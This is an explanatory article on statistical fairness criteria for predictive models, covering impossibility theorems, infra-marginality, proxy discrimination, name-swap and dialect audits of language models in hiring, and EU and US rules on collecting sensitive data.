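This is an identity, so it holds for any yes-or-no predictions, whether made by a person or a program. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. Here is the calculation for two groups of 1,000 people, with precision and true positive rate both at 0.8.

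| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive outcome | 500 | 200 |
| True positives (80% of these) | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (one for every four true positives) | 100 | 40 |
| People with a negative outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. Suppose the tool's precision and true positive rate had been the same for both races, at their overall values of 61% and 63%. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%. That is a gap of 16 points, compared with the 21 points ProPublica found.

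The identity does not determine which rate must differ. A tool could have equal precision and equal false positive rates if its true positive rate were 1.6 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, but it would then miss a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Equal true and false positive rates are also possible, but a higher-risk rating would then be correct less often for white defendants, and a judge would have reason to give it less weight in their cases.

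Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in error rates would affect sentences under a very simple rule, where everyone rated high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties, even if the tool satisfies predictive parity. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend get, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

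The hiring company's model also has equal precision and unequal base rates (50% for men and 40% for women), but these do not make its 20-point gap in true positive rates unavoidable. If precision and true positive rates were 80% for both sexes, the false positive rate would be 20% for men and 13% for women. The model could therefore satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity together, but not equalized odds as well.

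### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match actual outcome rates in each group separately.
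- Balance for the positive class: people with positive outcomes have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with negative outcomes have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If a score is calibrated, a group's scores add up to its number of positive outcomes, so its average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with positive outcomes and x the average score of people with negative outcomes. Then:

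p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p × (1 − y + x)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Then p = x/(1 − y + x) is also the same, so the base rates are equal. The only exception is when 1 − y + x is zero, which makes the division impossible. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this happens only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. In the hiring example, if scores are calibrated and people with poor evaluations have an average score of 0.30 in both groups, then people with good evaluations must average 0.70 among men and 0.55 among women.

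Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. The simplest way to meet all three is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing between people. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that outside the two exceptions, any way of scoring people is open to a natural charge of bias. Conversely, a vendor can often find some test that its model passes.

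### Equal selection against equal error rates

Demographic parity and equalized odds clash in a simpler way. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, analyse this conflict for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives:

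gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model selects people who will succeed at the same rate as people who won't, so it is no better than a lottery. The gap grows as the model improves, and for a perfect model it equals the full difference in base rates.

In their invented example, a bank preselects mortgage applicants. 33% of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with 10% of the 2,000 young workers. The bank can choose among three models. Each cell below gives the figure for experienced workers first.

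| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Model B | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Model C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

Model A passes both tests because it ignores everything about the applicants. Model B has equalized odds but selects experienced workers at a higher rate than young ones. Model C equalizes the selection rates by approving a larger share of the young workers who won't repay.

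The formula splits the hiring company's gap in selection rates into a part that comes from base rates and a part that comes from the model. If women had the same error rates as men, the gap would be 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 6 points. The actual gap is 20 points. Of the other 14, 8 come from the model's lower true positive rate for women and 6 from its lower false positive rate.

People often use demographic parity when they have no reliable outcome data, but without that data they can't see how equal selection rates affect error rates. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend examining base rates before relying on demographic parity. In these cases, that may mean collecting outcomes for at least a sample of people.

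### One threshold, unequal errors

Two groups with equal base rates can still have different error rates, because error rates also depend on how the chances of the outcome vary within each group. Suppose the hiring company knew each applicant's exact chance of a good evaluation and recommended everyone above 50%. The two invented groups below have 100 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
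| Chances of a good evaluation | 50 people at 90%, 50 at 10% | 50 people at 60%, 50 at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |

The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet every measure except the selection rate shows a large gap. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on what happens to people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates also average in many people far from the threshold, so they can differ between the groups even when the standard is the same.

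They can also hide a difference in standards. In a hypothetical example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), police search "blue" drivers once the chance of finding something reaches 25%, but search "red" drivers only once it reaches 30%. Blue drivers therefore face the harsher rule, even though the rates at which police search each group and find something suggest discrimination against red drivers.

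Corbett-Davies and Goel argue from this that the fair policy is usually to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They used the Broward County data to estimate the risk of arrest for a violent offence, for which the base rates were 21% among Black defendants and 12% among white defendants. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is at least 25%, so society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Black defendants will then have the higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalize the rates is to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps these thresholds in one sentence, but only this order fits its conclusion that white defendants face the stricter rule.) The court would then jail some white defendants who pose less risk than some Black defendants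 it releases. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, the harm from the more lenient rule would fall mostly on Black residents.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make the same point about medicine in an expanded version of the work, because a wish to punish a group is harder to suspect there. In a national health survey, about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they needed, and some white Americans would take one they didn't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that for almost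 every pair of risk distributions, the best single-threshold policy violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates.

One argument for requiring equal error rates is that it pushes developers to collect better information about the group with more errors. That would help Group B in the table, whose members are hard to tell apart. The argument fits Broward County less well, because the features there were about equally informative for Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging people at low and high risk and giving them their average score. The false positive rates became equal when the 76% figure had fallen to 57%, where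 50% is chance.

A group's false positive rate can also fall when its treatment gets worse. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 500 Black people for minor drug offences, COMPAS had rated them all low risk, and none had reoffended. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 35%, although nobody already in the data would have been treated better.

The case for a single threshold has its own weak points, several of which Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. It assumes that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it, and that a decision about one person has little effect on others. It also needs sound risk estimates, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated for Black and white applicants while it turns away nearly every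 creditworthy Black applicant who lives in a neighbourhood with many defaults. To detect this, an auditor would have to know which information the bank left out, because neither the thresholds nor the calibration plot would show it.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden extends the argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It considers only each person's own coin, not the room, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. But if one room has coins marked 90% and 10%, and the other has 60% and 40%, its error rates for the two rooms will be those of Groups A and B above.

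A condition is necessary for fairness only if every fair procedure meets it. The coin algorithm is fair but has unequal error rates and unequal precision, so Hedden argues that equality in these measures isn't necessary. Other mixes of coins violate demographic parity in the same way. His argument rules out as necessary every criterion he considers except calibration within groups, which he does not claim is sufficient for fairness. If he is right, nobody has to choose between two kinds of fairness because of the impossibility theorems, since fairness never required equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, and describe the theorems as mostly showing that several flawed criteria conflict.

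*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The mark on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a risk score usually comes from data about other people who resemble the person being scored. The four authors consider this a moral difference, so fairness might require a condition for people that it doesn't require for coins.

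The difference matters most for Group B. A score of 60% means that 60 out of 100 people with similar files did well, but unlike with a coin marked 60%, the company could learn more about an applicant, and an interview or a work sample might show that this one is almost certain to do well. If the company's files are less informative about women than about men, more of the women who would have done well lose out because the company knows so little about them. It is reasonable to call that unfair even though the scores are calibrated.

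Another objection is that the coins in the two rooms don't differ because of anyone's history, whereas past discrimination helps to explain why groups of people differ in arrests, income or health. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that it helps to explain differences in reoffending rates. They answer that this doesn't make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate, and that changing the estimate may not help anyone. They seem right about accuracy, but that doesn't settle who should bear the burden of a risk that past injustice helped to create.

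Hedden's example refutes the idea that unequal error rates are unfair by definition, but it is a weaker argument for no longer measuring them. In the coin case, we know the marks are accurate because Hedden stipulates it. A company looking at a 20-point gap doesn't know whether its scores are equally good for both groups, so the gap is a reason to find out.

### When close is good enough

The theorems rule out exact equality, which hardly anyone asks for in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets their three conditions must come from data with nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But "nearly" can include a wide range of values, and the theorem as they state it doesn't specify how close the base rates must be for a given tolerance.

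In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that the identity allows for two groups. Across all pairs of base rates, 3,640 combinations were possible under exact equality and 199,314 when each measure could differ by up to ten points between the groups. With a five-point tolerance, they found many possible combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They report that base-rate differences of 10 to 15 points are common.

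Parity tests are easier to pass together when they allow small gaps between groups. At the hiring company, if precision is 80% for men and 76% for women, and the true positive rate is 80% for both, the false positive rates are 20% and 17%, so all three gaps are under five points. For COMPAS, exactly equal precision and true positive rates left a 16-point gap in false positive rates. That gap falls to about 6 points if precision is 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and the true positive rates are 60% and 65%.

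That calculation shows only that the numbers are consistent with one another. COMPAS found only 52% of white reoffenders at 59% precision, so finding 65% of them at that precision would take a better predictor. The same caution applies to Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data. They had a program that could see the actual outcomes search for a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three conditions. They limited its precision to 70% so that it couldn't pick all the right people. The experiments show that a suitable selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find it.

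Even with this advantage, the program sometimes failed. The last column below gives the shares of people it could select while meeting all the conditions.

| Predicted outcome | Base rates | Workable selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | All |
| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Rural 40%, urban 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
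| German exam, Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Girls 4%, boys 11% | None |

The last row shows why the difference in base rates alone can mislead, since it is only about six points there. Bell and colleagues found that parity is easier to reach when base rates are near 50%. The identity suggests why parity is harder to reach for rare outcomes, at least when gaps are measured as ratios. It contains the factor p/(1 − p), which is 2.7 times as large for the boys as for the girls. If both groups had the same precision and true positive rate, the boys' false positive rate would therefore be 2.7 times the girls', even if both were tiny.

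Splitting people by several attributes at once makes it harder to pass more than one parity test, because the largest difference in base rates between groups stays the same or grows. Selecting fewer people usually helps, because a well-calibrated model has higher precision when it keeps only its highest-scoring candidates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that their criticism also applies to approximate parity, and a looser tolerance doesn't answer it. A model can keep every gap under five points by holding two groups to different standards, and a model that applies one standard to both can exceed that limit. The tolerance does change how readily a developer can blame a gap on mathematics. Before training a model, a team can use the base rates to calculate roughly how large a gap they force. After that calculation, the hiring company still has to explain 14 points of its 20-point gap in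 selection rates.

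## Does removing race or sex from the data remove its influence?

Deleting the race or sex column and retraining the model often doesn't remove the influence of race or sex, because other features, called proxy features, carry much of the same information. One example from Fairlearn is the US ZIP code, which correlates well with race. So the hiring company can't show that its model treats women fairly just by pointing out that sex isn't among its inputs.

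No single feature has to be a strong proxy. Suppose that job applications contain many small yes-or-no details, such as a sport or a college course, and that each detail applies to 60% of men and 40% of women. Someone who guesses an applicant's sex from one detail will be right 60% of the time. Someone who looks at 25 such details and goes with the majority will be right 85% of the time, and with 101 details the figure is 98%. (This assumes equal numbers of men and women, and details that are unrelated to one another within each sex. Real details overlap, so each new one adds less.)

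When the remaining features together reveal an attribute that was removed, such as sex, researchers call this redundant encoding. If sex helps to predict the recorded outcome, any combination of features that reveals sex helps too, and a model will tend to learn that combination in training, even if nobody programmed it to.

### A bank deletes the race column

Suppose a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions about 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. Half of each group has a high income. 90% of the white applicants live in the north of the city, and 90% of the Black applicants live in the south. The officers ignored postcodes but were biased against Black applicants. They approved 90% of high-income white applicants and 60% of high-income Black applicants. For low-income applicants, they approved 60% of those who were white and 30% of those who were Black. The model estimates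 the chance that an officer would have approved each person, and it approves everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%.

With race as an input, the model approves all the white applicants and half the Black applicants, a gap of 50 percentage points. The bank then deletes race and retrains the model on income and postcode.

| Income and area | White applicants | Black applicants | Officers' approval rate | Model without race |
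|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, north | 450 | 50 | 87% | Approves |
| High, south | 50 | 450 | 63% | Approves |
| Low, north | 450 | 50 | 57% | Approves |
| Low, south | 50 | 450 | 33% | Rejects |
| Approved by the model | 950 | 550 | | |

The gap is now 40 points, so postcode alone has reproduced 80% of the original. The officers never considered where anyone lived, so postcode predicts their decisions only because it is correlated with race. Deleting race mainly changed the outcome for people who live where their group is rare: 50 low-income Black applicants in the north gained a loan, and 50 low-income white applicants in the south lost one.

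If the bank also deletes postcode, only income remains, and the model approves half of each group. But a real bank's data has many more features, and some would probably reveal where people live.

### Three explanations for the same gap

Now suppose the bank uses only postcode to predict repayment and approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is above 80%. The applicants live in the same postcodes as before. The table gives repayment rates in three versions of the city.

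| | White, north | White, south | Black, north | Black, south | Everyone, north | Everyone, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only race matters | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 88% | 72% |
| Only postcode matters | 88% | 72% | 88% | 72% | 88% | 72% |
| Both matter | 89% | 81% | 79% | 71% | 88% | 72% |

In the first city, employers might lay off Black workers first wherever they live, so postcode predicts repayment only because it reveals race. In the second, a large factory in the south might have closed, which put everyone there at risk, and more Black people happen to live there. The third city has both problems. In all three, the bank's records show repayment rates of 88% in the north and 72% in the south, so it approves only people in the north, who include 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants.

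Demographic parity can't distinguish the three cities, but measures that use the recorded outcome give some evidence of which is which. In the first city, people of the same race repay equally often in the north and the south, so within each race the model's approvals predict repayment no better than chance. That pattern can easily disappear when a model combines a proxy with useful features. A second model that used only one plainly relevant feature, such as savings, could produce the same three columns of predictions, outcomes and groups if the people with enough savings happened to be the ones the first model approved.

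A gap of zero doesn't rule out a proxy either. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that hides a racial rule by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one. Suppose every postcode is either all white or all Black, and half of each group wants a loan. The lender makes offers only to people who want a loan in the white postcodes, and only to people who don't in the Black ones. Both groups get offers at a rate of 50%, but no Black person who wants a loan is offered one.

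### Looking for a proxy inside the model

Auditors can look for proxies by training a second model to predict the group from the features. This requires knowing the group of each person in at least a sample. Where nobody has recorded race, auditors often estimate it, which adds errors. In the bank's data, a guess based on postcode would be right 90% of the time. The lending model could therefore use postcode as a proxy for the group, but this test doesn't show whether it does. Datta and colleagues point out that almost any group can be predicted from enough features, so forbidding all such features would rule out most machine learning.

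Their own test has two conditions. A model has "proxy use" of race if one of its internal steps is strongly associated with race and the result of that step affects the decision. They measure association as follows, where X is the result of the step, Z is the group and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

association = 1 − (H(X given Z) + H(Z given X)) ÷ H(X and Z together)

The value is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Requiring each to predict the other prevents false alarms. For example, a full postcode may reveal race, but a rule that uses postcodes doesn't sort people by race if it favours an even mixture of Black and white postcodes.

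A step's influence is how often the decision changes when a person's result on that step is replaced with the result of someone chosen at random. The bank's model without race has two steps. The step that checks whether someone lives in the north has an association of 0.36 with race. Its influence is 0.25, because a random replacement differs half the time and matters only for the half of applicants with low incomes. This step is a proxy for race because it has both association and influence. The step that checks income also has an influence of 0.25, but it isn't a proxy because its association with race is zero.

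Datta and colleagues tried the method on US census records, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which classifies people by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question was about relationship status, which reveals most people's gender because the possible values include "husband" and "wife". A repair program then replaced a later question, about education, with a fixed answer. The relationship question stayed in the tree but had much less influence.

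People must still judge which proxies are acceptable when they use this method. In a set of Japanese credit records, the first question in the decision tree was whether the applicant had a job. The answer was associated with gender, but a lender could reasonably argue that it needs to know.

The test requires access to the model's internal steps and each person's group. Datta and colleagues implemented it for decision trees and similar models, and expected neural networks to need new techniques. Someone could also deliberately rewrite a program to avoid detection. A bigger problem is that the test can miss many weak proxies scattered across a model that have a strong effect only in combination, like the 101 details in the job applications.

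### Comparing like with like

Another approach, which researchers call conditional disparity, is to compare groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way. The model without race approves all of the bank's high-income applicants, but among low-income applicants it approves 90% of those who are white and 10% of those who are Black. The overall gap of 40 points is the average of no gap at high incomes and an 80-point gap at low incomes. Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms can also work within such categories, using "control features" added in version 0.6.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*.

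It is hard to choose which features to hold fixed. The comparison mixes people who really differ if the auditor leaves out a relevant feature, but holding too many fixed makes the gap disappear. The bank's model shows no gap among people with the same income and postcode, because it gives identical files identical answers. The same is true of any model without race as an input once every input is held fixed, however strong its proxies are. An audit can also miss discrimination by holding fixed a feature that past discrimination has shaped, such as a biased manager's evaluation.

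Causal path analysis divides an attribute's effect according to how it reaches the decision. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) divides the effect of sex on a résumé's score into a part that passes through education and experience, a part that passes through name and address, and a remaining "direct" effect. This requires a causal model and data on every variable in it. Real collections of résumés rarely include all that data, so the study generated 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and had language models and image-reading models score them from 0 to 100.

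In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute (sex or race), both the qualifications and the name-and-address proxies affected the score. In six, the direct and indirect effects almost cancelled out, so a check on the total effect would have found nothing. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's group. They take this as evidence that the models inferred the group from clues such as names. This is plausible, but an inference from a name ought to count as an effect through the name rather than a direct one. Their analysis merges rare categories of some variables to keep the estimates stable, so part of the "direct" effect may come from information lost in the merging. They have not yet tested whether the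 method recovers a bias deliberately planted in a model. Deciding which paths are acceptable is also a judgement, as they acknowledge, and it may differ between countries and jobs.

### Swapping the name

A name-swapping test sends a decision-maker two applications that are identical except for the name. It needs no recorded outcomes and no access to the model's internal steps. Economists developed it to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

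Changing the race entry in a file reveals little about a model like the bank's, which doesn't use that entry. A tester could also change the postcode, but would then have to decide what else should change. The method suits language models better because they process the whole résumé, including the name.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates for each posting. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Its answers differed between the two candidates in only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, and favoured the white name in 953 of those. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting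 for the number of tests. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that training to reduce bias overshot at first, then came closer to neutral in the newest models.

Averages can hide differences within a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit that used more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. It also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI assistant that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so human review may not correct a biased model.

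Models can respond differently to race when the clue is dialect rather than a name. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in two experiments. In the first, short biographies differed only in the name, and every model rated people with Black names more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. The second presented the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Every model rated the writers of the dialect versions less hireable, by 31 points on average, and the texts were 77 points less likely to be rated professional. Someone who audited these models only by swapping names would have concluded that they favoured Black applicants.

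The hireability comparison in dialect rests on 15 pairs of constructed texts, so the exact size of the penalty is uncertain, but its direction was the same in all 19 models. An employer might argue that a formal style matters for some jobs, which would make dialect a disputed case of a feature that both reveals the group and has some relevance. Earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues makes this defence less convincing as a full explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports their finding that models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt stated their race, but negative ones when only dialect implied it. It is less clear how far such associations affect real decisions, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) calls for studies of complete decision systems.

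Real résumés contain several clues to an applicant's race or sex. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. The male version had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

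The researchers then tested the clues separately, using 300 of the résumés and four of the models. Words coded as male, such as "decisive" in place of "empathetic", raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Deleting the name would therefore leave much of the gap in place. But the researchers chose these words to fit stereotypes, so the experiment doesn't show how often real applicants describe themselves this way.

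Tests of newer models have produced much weaker results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) swapped names in hiring, lending and medical triage on five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the ranking data for lending and triage were not.

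Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, more than any difference between groups. When candidates were identical apart from the name, the models always ranked them equal, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in these conditions is not evidence of how a model treats ordinary applications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on lists where the candidates also differed in quality, which the models identified as tests only 2% of the time.

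Even these used short prompts and simple profiles. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 work in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once prompts included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Names also carry information about education and income, so a difference in results between two names isn't necessarily due to race.

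### Removing the correlation

Some tools try to remove the proxy information and keep the features. Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover takes each feature z and fits a linear regression that predicts it from the sensitive feature s, measured from its average s̄. It then keeps only the part that the regression doesn't explain:

new z = z − w(s − s̄)

Here w is the slope of the regression. With two groups, w is the difference between their average values of z, so the procedure shifts each group's values to make the averages equal. The alpha setting lets the user mix the new values with the originals.

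In the bank's data, postcode is 1 for north and 0 for south, and race is 1 for white and 0 for Black. The average postcode value is 0.9 for white applicants and 0.1 for Black applicants, so w is 0.8. CorrelationRemover subtracts 0.4 from every white applicant's postcode value and adds 0.4 to every Black applicant's.

| | North | South | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
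| Black applicants | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The correlation with race is now zero, but each of the four values occurs in only one race, so a decision tree could be used to identify every applicant's race from the new column. The original postcode allowed a correct guess 90% of the time. The effect is extreme here because postcode has only two values. With a feature such as income, the shifted values of the two groups would overlap, though any difference in the spread or shape of their distributions would remain.

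Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* warns that non-linear relationships may remain, and recommends the method mainly for linear models, which add up weighted features. Even with a linear model, equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. If the bank approved everyone with a new value above 0.5, it would still approve 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. Fairlearn also requires the sensitive feature whenever it transforms data, including data on new applicants, so a bank that has deleted race can't use the method.

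### Using the sensitive feature openly

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that deleting a forbidden trait from the data is most likely to fail when the trait really does predict the outcome. The paper defines proxy discrimination narrowly, as a neutral practice that harms one group more than others and benefits the firm at least partly because of the practice's link to that group.

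Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it is associated with genetic risk, so the insurer is using a proxy for genetic information. Black customers may also be charged more as a result, but their race is probably not what makes membership predictive. In that case the insurer is not using a proxy for race. In principle, one can check this by adding each trait to the model separately. Membership should lose its predictive power when genetic information is added, but not when only race is.

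They distinguish three reasons why a forbidden trait might predict an outcome:

- The trait causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the illness. A model without genetic data can still learn from family history or visits to a support group's website.
- The trait stands in for something that is hard to measure. Sex predicts car accidents partly because young women tend to drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
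- The trait stands in for something measurable that is missing from the data. If a job favours tall people and the employer hasn't recorded height, a model might use viewing habits as a clue to sex, and sex as a clue to height.

More data should help in the third case, since the employer can record height. It may eventually help in the second, as devices that record sudden braking become common. In the first case, however, more data gives the model better proxies. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination by AI virtually inevitable when a forbidden trait has predictive power that no permitted data captures more directly. That condition is demanding, and they accept that several of these reasons usually operate together and are very hard to separate.

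For the same reason, they doubt that banning obvious proxies will work. US law forbids health insurers and employers to use family medical history as well as genetic test results, but a model can use shopping or web browsing data as a proxy instead. Another legal article, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on a variable's permitted "proxy power". A cap would require an agreed measure of that power, and calculating it would require knowing people's race.

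Prince and Schwarcz see promise in a remedy from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The bank first trains a model that includes race, so that the weight it gives postcode no longer includes what race explains. The bank then scores every applicant using the same average value for race. In the three cities, where half the applicants are white, the predicted repayment rates change as follows.

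| | Postcode alone: north, south | Race included, then averaged: north, south |
|---|---|---|
| Only race matters | 88%, 72% | 80%, 80% |
| Only postcode matters | 88%, 72% | 88%, 72% |
| Both matter | 88%, 72% | 84%, 76% |

The method distinguishes cases that a parity gap cannot, but removing a proxy effect does not always remove the gap. In the third city, people in the north are still the only ones above the bank's 80% threshold, so the bank still approves 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. The method also removes only what race itself explains. If loan officers had turned down everyone in the south because they thought of it as a Black area, the model would attribute those refusals to postcode and repeat them.

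Prince and Schwarcz list several objections. A firm that learns how well race predicts its outcome may be tempted to use it deliberately. Measuring people by race may be an affront in itself, and regulators may lack the skill to check the work. The law is also uncertain, since the method uses race explicitly in order to cancel its effect, and a court might treat that as discrimination. (Setting a separate threshold for each group is a more direct use of race, and a more contested one.)

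Even so, a bank that never records race can't make this correction or directly compare its approval rates by race. US mortgage lenders must report each applicant's race, gender and income, and most of this information is public. Prince and Schwarcz note that researchers have used it to find lending practices that disproportionately harmed protected groups, including cases of deliberate redlining, in which lenders refused to serve Black neighbourhoods.

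## What if group membership or the outcome is itself only estimated?

Many organisations have no record of people's race, so they fill Fairlearn's sensitive-feature column with estimates, called proxy group labels. The outcome column often contains a proxy outcome, which is a recorded substitute for the outcome of interest, such as arrests instead of crimes. Errors in either column can create an apparent gap between groups, hide a real one, or make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

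### Why the group column is often empty

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally bar them from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages. A lender must therefore show that it doesn't discriminate in issuing credit cards or car loans, even though it doesn't know its customers' race. It may ask applicants to volunteer their race for a compliance check, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Health plans lack data on race because collecting it is costly and patients fear discrimination, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

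In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include race, ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. A European company can therefore usually check for gaps by sex more easily than by ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set out this exception in a new Article 4a. It now covers companies that provide or use any AI system or model, not only high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing whenever it was "necessary", but the legislators kept the requirement that it be "strictly necessary".

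Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the safeguards for providers of high-risk systems. A provider may use the data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate for the purpose. It must also limit reuse of the data, protect it with state-of-the-art security and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

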